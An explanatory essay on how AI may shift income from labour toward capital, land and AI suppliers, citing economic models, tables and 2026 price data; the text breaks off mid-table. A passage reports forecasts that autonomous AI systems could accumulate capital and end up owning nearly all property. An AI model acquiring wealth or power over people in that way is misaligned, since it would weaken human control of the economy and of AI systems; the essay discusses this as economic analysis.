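Suppose capital earns a third of all income, or 50 cents for every dollar that labour earns, and capital per worker then rises tenfold. At σ = 0.5 the exponent is −1, so the ratio of capital income to labour income falls from 0.5 to 0.05, and capital's share of all income falls to about 5%. At σ = 2 the exponent is ½, so the ratio rises to 1.58 and capital's share rises to about 61%. The table also shows the effects on output and wages.

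| σ | Capital's share of income | Output | Wage | Total income from capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | × 1.4 | × 2.0 | × 0.2 |
| 1 | 33% | × 2.2 | × 2.2 | × 2.2 |
| 2 | 61% | × 3.0 | × 1.7 | × 5.4 |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 83% | × 4.0 | unchanged | × 10 |

More capital doesn't lower the wage in any row. At σ = 2, workers earn 72% more, even though their share of income drops from 67% to 39%. Wages fall when technology changes so that machines can do tasks that only people could do before. The formula describes only the accumulation of capital, with technology held fixed. Automation changes the formula, and it can happen while capital accumulates.

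### Piketty's theory in an automated economy

The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that wealth tends to become more concentrated with each generation, because rich people save more of their income and earn higher returns on it. In his account, only something like a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts this process. In December 2025, Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replied that Piketty's argument probably doesn't describe the past but will probably hold in the future.

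They start from the premise that concentrated ownership of something makes incomes unequal only if that thing earns a large part of national income. For example, two firms produce 60% to 80% of America's carrots, with hardly any effect on inequality. Capital's share of income in developed countries has historically varied between 20% and 40%. If σ is below 1, that share falls when rich people save more. Each saver's own income rises, but the extra capital lowers the combined returns of all other owners by more, and wages go up. Piketty's theory therefore holds only if σ is above 1.

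Most of the evidence, however, suggests that capital does not easily replace labour. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies that reached this conclusion, at least for the United States. Among technologically advanced countries, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. Inventors have also concentrated on saving labour, which makes sense only if labour is what limits production. If 100 workers and 1,000 robots did interchangeable work, improving the robots by 1% would raise output ten times as much as improving the workers by 1%. The leading economies have also grown at a roughly steady rate for centuries, whereas growth should have kept accelerating if machines could already multiply without more people to run them.

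Piketty's evidence comes from Britain and France in the mid-twentieth century, when capital was low relative to output and its share of income also dipped. If σ were below 1, the share should have risen. Trammell and Patel answer that both countries regulated capital unusually heavily at the time. They also cite Matthew Rognlie, who found that the capital stock and the capital share moved in opposite directions once he excluded housing and corrected for depreciation and changing prices.

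The case against Piketty's reading of history is strong, but all of these estimates describe economies in which machines needed operators, so they are weak evidence about σ once machines no longer need them. Trammell and Patel define full automation as a state in which capital is abundant and every product either can be made without labour or has a close substitute that can. People might still work, perhaps for very high wages, but extra robots would stay useful however many there were, and capital's share of income would approach 100%.

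Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, doubts that buyers will ever be indifferent to whether a person or a machine provides what they buy. He expects people to go on wanting podcasts, art and company from other people because people provide them. If machine-made goods get cheaper and households spend a growing share of their budgets on what people provide, labour remains the bottleneck and capital's share stops rising. Trammell and Patel accept this reasoning, since their definition fails if spending shifts rapidly to the human version. They disagree with Thompson about how large that shift would be, and nobody can yet measure it for products that machines have only begun to supply.

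### Wages on the way to full automation

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, examine what happens to wages before machines can do everything. In their model, production requires many tasks, and machines can do those below a level of complexity that rises over time. Suppose there are 100 tasks and ten units of capital for each unit of labour, and a unit of either does the same amount of work. Once machines can do 80 of the tasks, firms spread ten units of capital over those 80, or 0.125 each, and one unit of labour over the other 20, or 0.05 each. Labour is scarcer per task, so it earns more. Once machines can do 91 tasks, both figures are about 0.11, and a unit of labour earns only as much as a unit of capital, even though nine tasks still require people.

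The share of tasks at which this happens is

threshold = (K/L) / (1 + K/L)

or 50% when there is as much capital as labour and 91% when there is ten times as much. Wages start to fall before the threshold. If tasks are strong complements (an elasticity of 0.2 between them), the wage in the ten-to-one case rises until machines can do about 83% of the tasks and then drops by about 85%. The wage is therefore at its highest shortly before it collapses, so good wages in a partly automated economy are weak evidence that they will last.

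More capital raises the threshold, so wages depend on a race between automation and capital accumulation. Korinek and Suh simulate this race at four speeds.

| Scenario | Spread of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise roughly in line with output, which grows about 2% a year |
| AGI within 20 years | All tasks in 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
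| AGI within 5 years | All tasks in 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst | Many tasks quickly, then a long tail of hard ones | Collapse, then start growing again around year 9 |

The dates depend on assumed values for saving, depreciation and the difficulty of tasks, so the order of events is more informative than the years. The model also assumes that one representative household does all the work and owns all the capital. In the 20-year scenario, wages collapse, but output eventually grows by 18% a year and the household becomes very rich. A real household that owned no capital would experience only the collapse in wages. In an extension where machines also do research, faster technical progress eventually raises wages again.

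Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, follows wages all the way to the end of the process. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, assumes that computers can in principle do all work and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. A worker is then worth the computing power she saves:

wage = A × (computing power needed to do her work)

where A is what one unit of computing power adds to output. If a unit adds $500 a year and her job would take 100 units, she earns $50,000. Suppose that replacing the whole workforce would take a million units and that the economy also has a million units of actual computing power. Workers and computer owners each receive half of all income. When the computers have grown to 99 million units, the labour share is 1%, yet she still earns $50,000.

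Restrepo estimates the brain's computing power at 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that of all the world's computers at about 10^21. By those estimates, eight billion brains have at least 80,000 times the computing power of all the computers, so the labour share could stay high for a long time. But machines might do a job with far less computing power than a brain has, and then both the wage and the labour share would be lower.

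Restrepo also proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. If they were lower, a group of workers could withdraw, produce things the old way and earn what they used to. But some groups of workers can lose even if the total rises, and the proof fails if the breakaway group needs land or energy that the AI economy is bidding for. The proof also compares wages with those in an economy that has no computing power or other capital. Similarly, the wage that remains after the collapse in Korinek and Suh's basic model is what people would earn with no automation. Workers today earn much more than that because they work with a great deal of capital, and neither result guarantees they would keep the difference.

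The formula would also limit the pay of Thompson's podcasters. Restrepo assumes that enough computing power could make up for the lack of a human touch, for example by running a tireless AI therapist as skilled as the best human ones. The price of that computing power is then the most a human therapist can charge. That limit does not apply if some clients want a person however good the machine is.

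The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects to the assumption that capital grows without limit. He finds it plausible that AI will raise capital's share of income, but considers a rise from 30% to 70% very different from a rise to 100%. Savers want perhaps 3% a year for waiting, and AI hardware may lose 30% of its value a year because better hardware keeps arriving. On these figures, nobody will buy another machine unless it earns 33% a year. For the labour share to reach zero, returns must stay above that rate forever, however many machines already exist.

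This is a good reason to doubt the figure of 100%. It applies to Restrepo too, because he takes the growth of computing power as given and doesn't ask who would pay for it. But obsolescence limits growth less than Albrecht suggests. Hardware becomes obsolete quickly because each dollar buys much more computing power than it did a year earlier, so total computing power can keep growing even if investment doesn't. If progress stopped, most of the obsolescence would too. And a rise from 30% to 70% would more than double the share of income that goes to owners.

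### Who would own the machines

The United States has a Gini coefficient of 0.42 for income before redistribution and, according to Trammell and Patel, 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or more debts than assets. If all income came from capital and everybody held the same mix of assets, income would become as unequal as wealth.

Trammell and Patel expect a higher figure, because poorer households hold much of their wealth in their homes, while automation would mainly benefit companies. In 2023 the wealthiest 1% of American households owned 54% of the publicly traded shares that households held, the next 9% owned 39%, the next 40% owned 6%, and the bottom half owned 1%. These figures imply a Gini of 0.90 if ownership is equal within each group. Ownership within the groups is unequal, so the true Gini must be higher.

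If everyone faced equal taxes, saved at the same rate, earned the same returns and had no shocks to their wealth, income inequality would settle at a high level, perhaps a Gini of 0.95. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. But people save at different rates. Suppose two families start with the same fortune and earn 10% a year, but one saves 80% of that income and the other saves 40%. After 50 years, the first fortune has grown 47-fold and the second sevenfold. In today's economy, such saving lowers returns and raises wages, which helps everyone who works and limits inequality, but under full automation it no longer has these effects.

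Large fortunes also tend to earn higher returns. Piketty found that the largest American university endowments earned the highest returns between 1980 and 2010, probably because they could pay for better managers and had a wider choice of investments. Trammell and Patel think access to private companies will widen the gap in returns. Private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% in 2025. Trammell and Patel attribute the rise to the growing importance of technology that outsiders find hard to value and that loses value if the company publishes the details. When they wrote, a foreign ruler could invest directly in Elon Musk's xAI, but a worker could not buy its shares through a retirement account.

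The stock listings of AI companies in 2026 partly address this complaint, since any saver can buy listed shares. Savers already had some indirect access, because listed companies such as Microsoft owned stakes in private ones. But people who buy when a company lists gain only from its later growth. Suppose private investors buy in when a company is worth $1 billion, and it lists at $500 billion and then doubles. Someone who bought on the first day has twice her money, while the early investors have about a thousand times theirs, before subtracting dilution from new shares. The listings would greatly weaken Trammell and Patel's argument only if AI companies began to list while they were still small.

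The projection assumes that owners keep what they own. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises but finds the unstated ones hard to believe. These are that humans remain the main owners of capital when machines are far more capable than they are, and that courts or governments respect property claims of any size indefinitely. Mowshowitz expects AI systems to end up with nearly all property if the law lets them own it, since they would be the best investors, and to find it hard to do business if the law doesn't.

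*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* describes one such outcome, in which autonomous AI systems accumulate capital alongside people. Inequality among people may then rise for a time before falling, because machines capture the growth while most people still earn their income from work in a small human economy. Weak property rights are therefore a serious objection to the prediction that today's rich families will own the future economy. But they would also put workers' savings at risk, because a state or machine that could disregard a billionaire's shares could also disregard a pension.

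### Workers who also own shares

Full automation is hypothetical, but AI may already be changing the balance between wages and returns on capital for people who have both. In the Federal Reserve's 2022 survey, 58% of families held shares directly or through funds and retirement accounts, though the median holding in the bottom half was just $12,600 (Beren, 2026, *58% of Americans Own Stocks*). Only 21% of families owned individual shares directly. Stocks made up a record 33% of household wealth by the end of 2025, compared with about 27% at the peak of the internet boom in 2000 (Axios, 2026, *Stocks drive record share of American wealth*).

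Gains in stock prices have mostly gone to people who were already rich. The top 1% held 31.7% of U.S. wealth in the third quarter of 2025, nearly as much as the bottom 90% combined, according to Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026). Three good stock market years were the main reason for the recent rise in the top 1%'s share. The economist Mark Zandi told CBS News that surging stock prices were widening the wealth gap, and CBS attributes much of the previous year's gain in stock prices to investment in AI.

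If AI cuts an analyst's salary by $20,000 a year and raises the return on capital from 5% to 7%, she needs $1 million in capital to break even. If she owns $12,600, the higher return earns her an extra $252 a year.

Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli (2025), economists at Stanford and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), made a similar comparison for the whole British workforce in *AI Adoption and Inequality*. They used a survey of the jobs, incomes and assets of 28,588 employees in 14,780 households between April 2016 and March 2020. They ranked occupations by how far AI's abilities overlap with those the job requires, and counted the top 30% (by hours worked) as exposed. About 60% of workers at the 90th percentile of income had exposed jobs, against 15% at the 10th percentile. Low earners were more exposed to earlier automation because they did more of the routine work. High earners also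 had the most wealth and kept a larger share of it in assets such as company shares, whose value AI is likely to raise.

Rockall and colleagues put these facts into a model in which each income percentile does its own kind of work. The wage in a group is

w = (1 − α) × η × Y / l

where α is the share of its tasks that capital performs, η is the group's weight in production, Y is total output and l is the number of workers. Suppose AI raises α from 0.3 to 0.4 for one group and output grows by 10.6%. That group's wage falls by about 5%, while a group whose tasks AI can't do gains 10.6%. Returns on capital rise as well, because firms want more capital and savers don't supply enough to bring returns back down.

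Nobody knows how large AI's effect will be. The baseline scenario assumes that AI will raise capital's share of income by 5.5 percentage points between 2014 and 2048, as much as automation did between 1980 and 2014. Another scenario allows for complementarity by raising η in jobs whose social and physical setting makes people harder to replace. A variant adds a general gain in productivity. In the last scenario, firms choose how much AI to adopt as its cost falls by 80%, the same as the fall in the quality-adjusted price of industrial robots. Changes in the Gini coefficient are in points on a 0 to 100 scale.

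| Scenario | Wage Gini | Wealth Gini | Capital share (points) | Output | Average wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier automation | +2.05 | +6.89 | +5.5 | +9.6% | +0.2% |
| AI, baseline | −1.73 | +7.18 | +5.5 | +10.6% | +0.2% |
| AI with complementarity | −0.22 | +7.16 | +5.5 | +10.6% | +0.2% |
| The same, plus a general productivity gain | −0.22 | +7.16 | +5.5 | +12.2% | +1.6% |
| AI, firms choose adoption | −3.91 | +13.67 | +10.2 | +20.7% | −0.5% |

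In the baseline, AI narrows wage inequality because it does more of the tasks of well-paid people, while the lowest earners benefit from higher output. But the best-paid workers' income from capital rises by more than their wages fall, so their total income goes up considerably. When AI can complement workers, wage inequality hardly changes, because many high earners become more productive. When firms can choose how much AI to adopt, they adopt much more, since replacing a high-paid worker saves more than replacing a low-paid one. Output then grows by a fifth and the average wage falls slightly.

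The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. The survey firmly establishes that well-paid people have both the most exposed jobs and the most capital. The large increase in wealth inequality is partly due to the model's design, which lets only a tenth of households invest in capital. In the model, workers also can't change occupation or lose their jobs, and AI creates no new kinds of work. The exposure index dates from 2021, before ChatGPT. Still, the model shows how studies of pay alone could find that AI reduces inequality while the gap in total resources grows.

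Well-paid employees with savings complicate the argument about skill and capital. Their skill has lost value and their assets have gained value, consistent with premise 3, but they could buy those assets because their skill once paid well. A young graduate with the same ability and no savings suffers the same fall in wages, without any gains on assets to offset it.

### Taxing capital

Governments could tax the owners of capital and share out the money. Trammell and Patel recommend a steeply progressive tax on capital, coordinated across countries, with especially high rates on large inheritances. They argue that full automation would make redistribution easier in one respect, because the state would no longer need to let people keep much of their income to encourage hard work. But such a tax would discourage saving, which would by then be the main source of growth.

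Investors could also move capital abroad more easily. When one of two countries raises its tax, investors can put all their new money into the other. The low-tax country would then have twice as much capital as the high-tax one after about a decade if the return is 5% a year, or after one year if it is 100%. Trammell and Patel therefore think the tax needs international agreement, but they expect agreement to become harder to reach, because the country that attracted the most capital could soon outgrow all the others.

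Albrecht argues that even a worldwide tax on income from capital could hurt workers, because people who can't escape it by moving their money abroad can still spend the money instead of investing it. Suppose savers insist on earning 5% after tax, and governments take half of all income from capital. Investments must then earn 10% before tax, so nobody funds those that would have earned between 5% and 10%. Workers have less equipment and produce less. With σ = 1 and no depreciation, capital per worker falls by 65% and wages by 29%. If the economy used to produce $100, of which workers received $67, they now earn $47, or $59 if the government gives them all the revenue from the tax.

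That example assumes that savers respond fully to the tax, which would take many years, and that workers need capital to be productive. The second assumption fails under full automation. In Restrepo's formula, the wage doesn't depend on the number of computers, so a tax that slows their growth raises money to share out without lowering wages. Albrecht's objection is therefore strongest during the transition, which is the period he says policy should focus on. Mowshowitz thinks that after the transition a very small tax would keep everyone in comfort, provided that governments still had the power to collect it.

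Rockall and colleagues simulate a 15% tax on capital in the scenario where firms choose how much AI to adopt, with the revenue paid out equally to all households. The tax lowers the wealth Gini by 3.74 points and leaves the poorest households better off, but it also reduces output by 26.9% and average wages by 11.8%. The same tax after the earlier wave of automation reduces them by 15.5% and 8.7%. Since AI had raised output by 20.7%, the economy would end up about 12% smaller than it was before AI. The loss from this moderate tax is so large because investment responds strongly in this model, and other models could give a much smaller loss.

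What governments tax also matters. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* predicts that a "token tax" on the use of AI models would reduce inequality at first but raise less and less revenue relative to the size of the economy. AI software can be copied freely, so in the long run income would shift to whatever remained scarce. That would be either human work or, after full automation, the computers and robots that run the software.

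The same paper favours taxes on that hardware and other capital, or universal basic capital, which gives every citizen a stake in companies. The stake would grow with the economy without politicians having to raise it, and would give each household some income to help offset lost wages. The paper adds that citizens must not be able to sell or accumulate these stakes, or ownership would become concentrated again.

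## Data, computing power and market position held by firms

The payout from a citizen's stake in companies would depend on which companies keep the gains from AI, and how much they keep. A business that saves money with AI has to pay its AI supplier, and may also have to cut prices to match its rivals or raise pay to keep its staff.

### Following one dollar

Suppose AI saves an insurer $1 in handling each claim, before the insurer pays for the AI. As in the consulting example, competing suppliers would charge little more than the AI costs to run, while a sole supplier could take nearly the whole dollar. The rest goes mostly to customers if rival insurers have made the same saving and compete on price. The insurer keeps more if rivals lack its claims records or customers find it hard to leave. Its staff get part of what it keeps, and how much they get depends on how easily they could find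 another job and how costly they are to replace.

In the table, suppliers take 10 cents when they compete, and a sole supplier takes 80. Insurers that compete hard pass 90% of the rest to customers, while those sheltered from competition pass on 20%. Staff get a fifth of what remains, or a twentieth where marked.

| Suppliers | Insurers | Supplier gets | Insurer keeps | Staff get | Customers get |
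|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several | Compete hard | 10¢ | 7¢ | 2¢ | 81¢ |
| Several | Sheltered | 10¢ | 58¢ | 14¢ | 18¢ |
| Several | Sheltered, share little with staff | 10¢ | 68¢ | 4¢ | 18¢ |
| One | Compete hard | 80¢ | 2¢ | Under 1¢ | 18¢ |

Where insurers compete hard, they make hardly any profit, so even generous profit-sharing pays out little. People who lost their jobs to the AI then benefit only as insurance customers.

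So far, AI suppliers seem to receive only a small part of what businesses save on labour. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) estimates that the businesses most exposed to AI replace $1 of spending on labour with about 3 cents of spending on AI. (The study also gives a 20- to 25-fold saving, which would make it 4 or 5 cents.) On those figures, at least 95 cents of each dollar cut from labour spending is left for the business and its customers. The estimate describes individual firms and does not show that AI reduces employment overall, since businesses may also hire people to run it. The price of AI could also rise once firms depend on it.

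### A supplier with market power

In a chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation, Athey and Scott Morton (2025) examine what a dominant AI supplier could do. Their chapter, *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, models a country that buys its AI from a single foreign company. One sector can use AI to make many varieties of a product, and the other employs only people. Firms that adopt AI no longer need unskilled workers, who all move to the other sector and push down wages there.

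The supplier can charge each firm a usage fee for every unit it produces and an access fee for using AI at all. It can raise the usage fee until a firm would do better by going back to human workers. If there is no access fee, the limit is

highest usage fee = unskilled labour saved per unit × unskilled wage after adoption

The wage is lower after adoption because so many people have lost their old jobs. This cheap labour limits what the supplier can charge.

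Suppose a product takes $40 of skilled work and $60 of unskilled work, and AI adoption cuts the unskilled wage by 40%. The unskilled work would now cost $36, so a sole AI supplier could charge up to $36 to replace it, and the product would cost $76 to make instead of $100. If several suppliers competed and the AI cost $2 to run, the product would cost $42. Suppose also that households spend half their income on such products and that other prices and wages stay the same. The displaced workers' pay would then buy about 31% less than before with a single supplier and 7% less with competing suppliers.

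Athey and Scott Morton call this "double harm" because displaced workers can lose when cheap AI arrives and again when market power raises its price. In a standard model, more expensive AI would help these workers, because firms would use less of it and hire more people. In their model, a firm either adopts AI or doesn't, so a higher fee brings back no jobs until it is high enough to make the firm stop using AI. The higher fee also raises the prices that workers pay as customers.

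An access fee also does harm, because fewer firms can cover their fixed costs and customers have less choice. If a government caps only one of the fees, the supplier raises the other, so Athey and Scott Morton want regulators to watch both. They also suggest public spending on services such as health care and teaching, where displaced workers could be productive.

The chapter has no estimate of what suppliers charge, and its results depend on there being a single supplier whose profits leave the country. In the United States, much of the profit would go to domestic shareholders, so the harm to national income would be smaller. Displaced workers who own no shares would still gain little from this. The single-supplier assumption is easier to dispute, and Athey and Scott Morton say that open models and fast followers could restrain prices.

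### Proprietary and interchangeable AI

Cheap AI could still leave most of the gain with a few of the firms that use it. In their March 2026 paper, since replaced, Chen and Meng describe two regimes. In the proprietary one, AI is worth most to firms that already have plenty of data, computing power and well-organised routines. Each firm's profit is proportional to

K^(η / (1 − γ))

where K is the firm's stock of these assets, η is the percentage by which output rises when K rises by 1%, and γ is the same measure for labour. Chen and Meng set γ at 0.55 and estimate that AI raises η from 0.142 to 0.323, so the exponent goes from 0.32 to 0.72. A firm with ten times as many assets as its rival used to earn about twice the profit and now earns about five times as much.

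How much of this employees receive depends on the rent-sharing elasticity, the percentage by which pay rises when profit rises by 1%. At Chen and Meng's value of 0.20, the larger firm used to pay 16% more than the smaller one for the same ability and now pays 39% more. AI makes pay more equal within each firm but widens the gap between firms. Strong profit-sharing therefore makes wages more unequal in this regime, because only people at the richest firms benefit.

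In the other regime, AI is a commodity that any firm can buy cheaply. Owning more data or computers than a rival then matters less than it used to, and levelling prevails no matter how much firms share with their staff.

The regime depends on whether producing with AI takes more capital than producing without it. Chen and Meng think it plausibly does, because the five largest AI labs spent over $10 billion on computing in 2024. But that is the cost of building AI, and a firm that uses another company's model may need only a subscription. The labs' spending is therefore weak evidence of whether AI favours large users over small ones.

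The calibration, which sets the model's numbers to match published facts, cannot settle whether inequality rises. It gives an increase of 0.005 in the Gini coefficient, but that increase was one of the six facts it was set to match. Without that target, the coefficient falls by 0.009. Even if AI is proprietary, the sign of the change in inequality flips when the rent-sharing elasticity passes about 0.17, well inside the range of 0.07 to 0.25 found in earlier research.

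The calculation also compares only two changes in the spread of wages, so it leaves out profits that never reach employees. This makes weak profit-sharing look equalising. If firms shared no profit at all, the model's Gini would fall by 0.014, even though shareholders would keep the whole gain.

### Tholen's case that AI owners collect rent

In *From human capital to asset ownership*, the sociologist Gerbrand Tholen (2026) separates AI's effect on workers' bargaining power, which Tholen calls "substitutability", from the question of who receives the gains. Once an employer can cheaply buy knowledge that only graduates used to have, a graduate who threatens to leave has less leverage, whichever company supplies the tool. Competition among suppliers weakens the graduate's position further by making the substitute cheaper.

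Tholen's other mechanism is enclosure. The owners of chips, cloud platforms and proprietary models charge for access and make it costly to switch, so they collect gains that would otherwise spread through the economy. Only a few companies can afford to build this infrastructure, and Nvidia makes more than 80% of high-performance AI chips.

There is some evidence for substitutability. *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) compared American jobs at the 10th and 90th percentiles of exposure to generative AI. Greater exposure was associated with a 4.9% fall in wages, a 10.8% fall in starting wages and no detectable change in employment. Exposed workers also moved between employers less often. We would expect these results if workers had fewer good alternatives, but lower demand for their work could also produce them.

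Enclosure is more controversial, even among critics of capitalism. In *Monopoly or Competition?*, Maher and Aquanno (2026) use the case of Amazon to argue that theories of monopoly misdescribe today's large corporations. In Tholen's summary, they object that anyone who calls every return on a scarce asset rent can no longer distinguish rent from profit, and sees monopoly everywhere. Real rent requires barriers that keep other investors out, and should show up as returns that stay above average. Maher and Aquanno say that even the leading technology firms do not pass this test.

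According to Socialist Project's *A Prime Competitor*, cloud computing brings in 68% of Amazon's profits from a small part of its revenue, which looks like rent. But Amazon has only 30% of the cloud market, against 25% for Microsoft and 11% for Google, and it has to keep investing heavily to stay ahead, so the profits could instead be the return on that investment.

Tholen replies that the argument does not require AI companies to earn unusually high profits, because "rent" here means income from controlling an asset that others need. Tholen therefore doesn't think the losses at OpenAI and Anthropic undermine the argument. The companies are still investing in that asset, and they collect rent from their users while paying rent to the owners of chips and data centres.

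This answers the objection about words but gives up much of the economic claim. If a cloud company earns only an ordinary return on its data centres, competition has already passed the rest of the gain to customers. But Tholen also says that infrastructure owners take the gains instead of competing them away, a claim that can be tested against prices.

### Prices and open models in 2026

The prices of AI models fell sharply in the summer of 2026. On 30 July OpenAI cut the price of its small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80%. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, points out that without the cut, Luna would have offered less quality for the money than the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. In August, according to Huxiu's *中国AI涨价美国降价* (2026), OpenAI cut the output price of its larger Sol model for three months, from $30 to $20 per million tokens (the fragments of text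 that AI companies charge for). Google launched a model at half its predecessor's price, and Anthropic cancelled a planned 50% price increase.

OpenAI said its models had become more efficient. Even a monopolist would usually lower its price somewhat if its costs fell, so the price cuts do not prove that competition is strong. But *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the price of closed models of middling ability dropped suddenly, with no similar drop among open models, which suggests that something other than technology contributed.

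Some Chinese prices rose instead. Huxiu reports that the output price of Kimi K3 was more than 3.5 times its predecessor's, and that DeepSeek had announced large increases. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhou, 2026) describes some Chinese labs cutting prices by as much as 99% and at least one charging as much as the leading American labs. Suppliers can evidently charge more for a model that is hard to match.

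Developers of the best AI models may not be able to charge a premium for long. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on rented computers, so its developer cannot control access to it. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months in the first part of 2026. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported that in October Epoch put the lag at six to seven months for cyber capabilities, close to the four to seven months that the UK's AI Security Institute had found. The leader can earn a rent by charging a premium for a few months, but then has to pay for a better model to keep it.

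Customers do not always choose the cheaper model. *State of AI* (2026) examined traffic through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. Closed models kept about 70% of the traffic on average, even though Chinese open-weight models grew from almost nothing in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks. Switching is unusually easy on OpenRouter. It would be harder for a bank that has built its procedures around one supplier, so Tholen's idea of lock-in fits the bank better.

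*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) concludes that competitive pressure falls mainly on the models themselves. Suppliers may be better protected in what surrounds the models, such as distribution, proprietary data and customer relationships. On this evidence, enclosure poorly describes the market for models. The case for enclosure is stronger in chips, where one company has most of the market.

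### Which employees get a share

American data suggest that employees receive less than their usual part of the gain. Makridis and Johnston, in a 2026 article for ProMarket, compared industries within each state by how exposed their pre-pandemic jobs were to AI. A standard deviation more exposure went with 10% more output by 2024 and a 4.8% larger wage bill. Since wages are about 60% of output, the extra wages equal 2.9% of the original output, or 29 cents of each extra dollar. Keeping the labour share constant would have taken 60 cents. (The article says the labour share falls by five percentage points, but these figures imply about three.)

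The 29-cent figure is uncertain. Johnston and Makridis (2026) put the rise in output at 7% in the abstract of their working paper, *AI, Output, and Employment*. With that figure and the same wage bill, workers would receive 41 cents. The effects also begin in 2021, when few firms used generative AI, so something else may have favoured the same local industries.

Most of the 29 cents went to additional employees. Employment rose by 3.9% and the wage bill per worker by only about 0.9%, so about 23 cents paid for extra people and 5 or 6 cents for higher average pay. Danish research by Humlum and Vestergaard, cited in *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), found that 3% to 7% of the productivity gains from chatbots reached wages, which agrees well with the 5 or 6 cents. The employers studied in *Beliefs about Bots* expected to gain financially from automation but did not plan comparable wage increases.

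Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, estimate that adopting AI raised labour productivity at European firms by 4% without reducing employment. The productivity gains were concentrated in medium and large firms. Workers at adopting firms earned more, but these firms were also more innovative and may have paid better before they adopted AI.

Employees share in profits mainly when their employer has to compete for them. Makridis and Johnston found that the job gains were concentrated in states where people often changed employers, and that wage gains were smaller in states where they did so less often. They also found that employment rose by about 4% in jobs that AI can do only with human help, while total wages fell slightly in jobs it can do alone.

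Shares give employees a more direct stake in the company's gains, and at a successful AI company they can matter more than salary. Suppose an engineer takes $200,000 of her pay in shares, and the company's value then grows fivefold, making her shares worth $1 million. An equally skilled colleague who joins after the rise also receives $200,000 in shares but has missed the $800,000 gain. The engineer's skill got her the job, but her gain is a return on capital and came partly from joining early. Staff at the insurer that buys the company's AI receive none of that gain, however well they use the product.

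### The price of a leading AI researcher

The best-paid AI researchers seem to contradict the argument that AI shifts rewards away from skill. Tholen cites a New York Times report from July 2025 that some were negotiating pay packages worth $250 million. They sell a cognitive skill to the companies that have gone furthest in automating such skills.

This fits premise 1, that scarcity determines pay, but counts against premise 4, that the scarce complements are mainly things other than human ability. Jackson and Kanik's model offers an explanation, in which pay rises fastest for people who build AI because of what they produce, even if they are no harder to replace than doctors.

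Researchers are also worth more to employers with more capital. If a company spends $10 billion a year on computing and a researcher finds a way to get 2% more out of it, the idea is worth $200 million a year. At a university with $1 million to spend on computing, the same idea would save $20,000. A few companies with enormous budgets can therefore bid against each other for the same few people, and pay them far more than equally able scientists whose work doesn't need that much computing power.

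The counterexample holds, but only for very few workers, and only as long as AI cannot find such improvements itself. If it could, companies would still need the computers but would have much less reason to compete to hire the researchers.

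## Land and other things in fixed supply

Land within walking distance of a San Francisco office is in fixed supply, unlike computers. If AI makes skilled work cheap and machines plentiful, more income could go to the owners of such land, as George predicted would happen with machinery. How much they gain depends on demand for the land as well as its scarcity. Since 2025, owners of some sites near AI companies and data centres have made very large gains, while home values in most of the United States have hardly changed.

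### Ricardo's theory on three sites

Ricardo explained rent by comparing land of different quality. Suppose three sites each take $60 of labour and equipment to farm, and produce grain worth $100, $80 and $60. A farmer on the poorest site only covers her costs, so she can pay no rent. On the best site she would have $40 left over, but farmers bid against each other for that site until the landowner gets the whole $40. The rents are therefore $40, $20 and $0. In this theory, expensive grain causes high rents, rather than the reverse.

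AI now halves the cost of farming each site, to $30.

| | Rent of best site | Rent of middle site | Rent of poorest site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $40 | $20 | $0 |
| Cost halves, price of grain holds | $70 | $50 | $30 |
| Cost and price both halve | $20 | $10 | $0 |

The amount of land is the same whether or not the price of grain falls. If the price holds, landowners collect the entire $90 saving. If the price halves too, buyers pay $120 less for the same grain. Of that, $90 comes from the lower costs and $30 from the landowners.

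Whether the price holds depends on demand and the amount of spare land. If there is plenty of idle land as good as the poorest farmed site, newcomers keep planting until the price of grain falls to the cost of growing it there, which is half the old price. If there is no spare land, cheaper inputs still make it worthwhile to farm existing sites more intensively, so the price can hold only if buyers want the extra grain at that price.

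George thought they would, because people want more as they become able to afford more. He applied the theory to cities, where sites differ in access to employers, customers and neighbours rather than in soil. He also expected labour-saving inventions to bring poorer land into use and so raise the rent on all better land. In the example, a fourth site that produces $40 of grain becomes worth farming once costs fall to $30 and the price of grain holds.

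Producing a consulting report or a computer program takes hardly any land, so as AI makes these cheaper, its effect on landowners depends largely on how people spend the money they save. Landowners gain if people spend it on houses near the sea, but gain little if people buy more software.

### When machines multiply and land does not

In Korinek and Stiglitz's model, machines replace workers perfectly and doubling every input doubles output. Wages can hold steady if companies can reproduce everything that labour works with. If production also needs land, wages fall and landowners eventually receive the gains.

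Korinek and Stiglitz argue this last step in words and do not estimate its size. To see what could determine it, suppose that land earns 5% of income, which is roughly what Trammell and Patel give as the share of all natural resources today. Machines and other capital then increase everything else used in production tenfold. The new wage, as a multiple of the old one, is

(growth in output / growth in everything except land)^(1/σ)

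where σ is now the elasticity of substitution between land and everything else.

| σ | Output | Land's share of income | Total rent | Wage |
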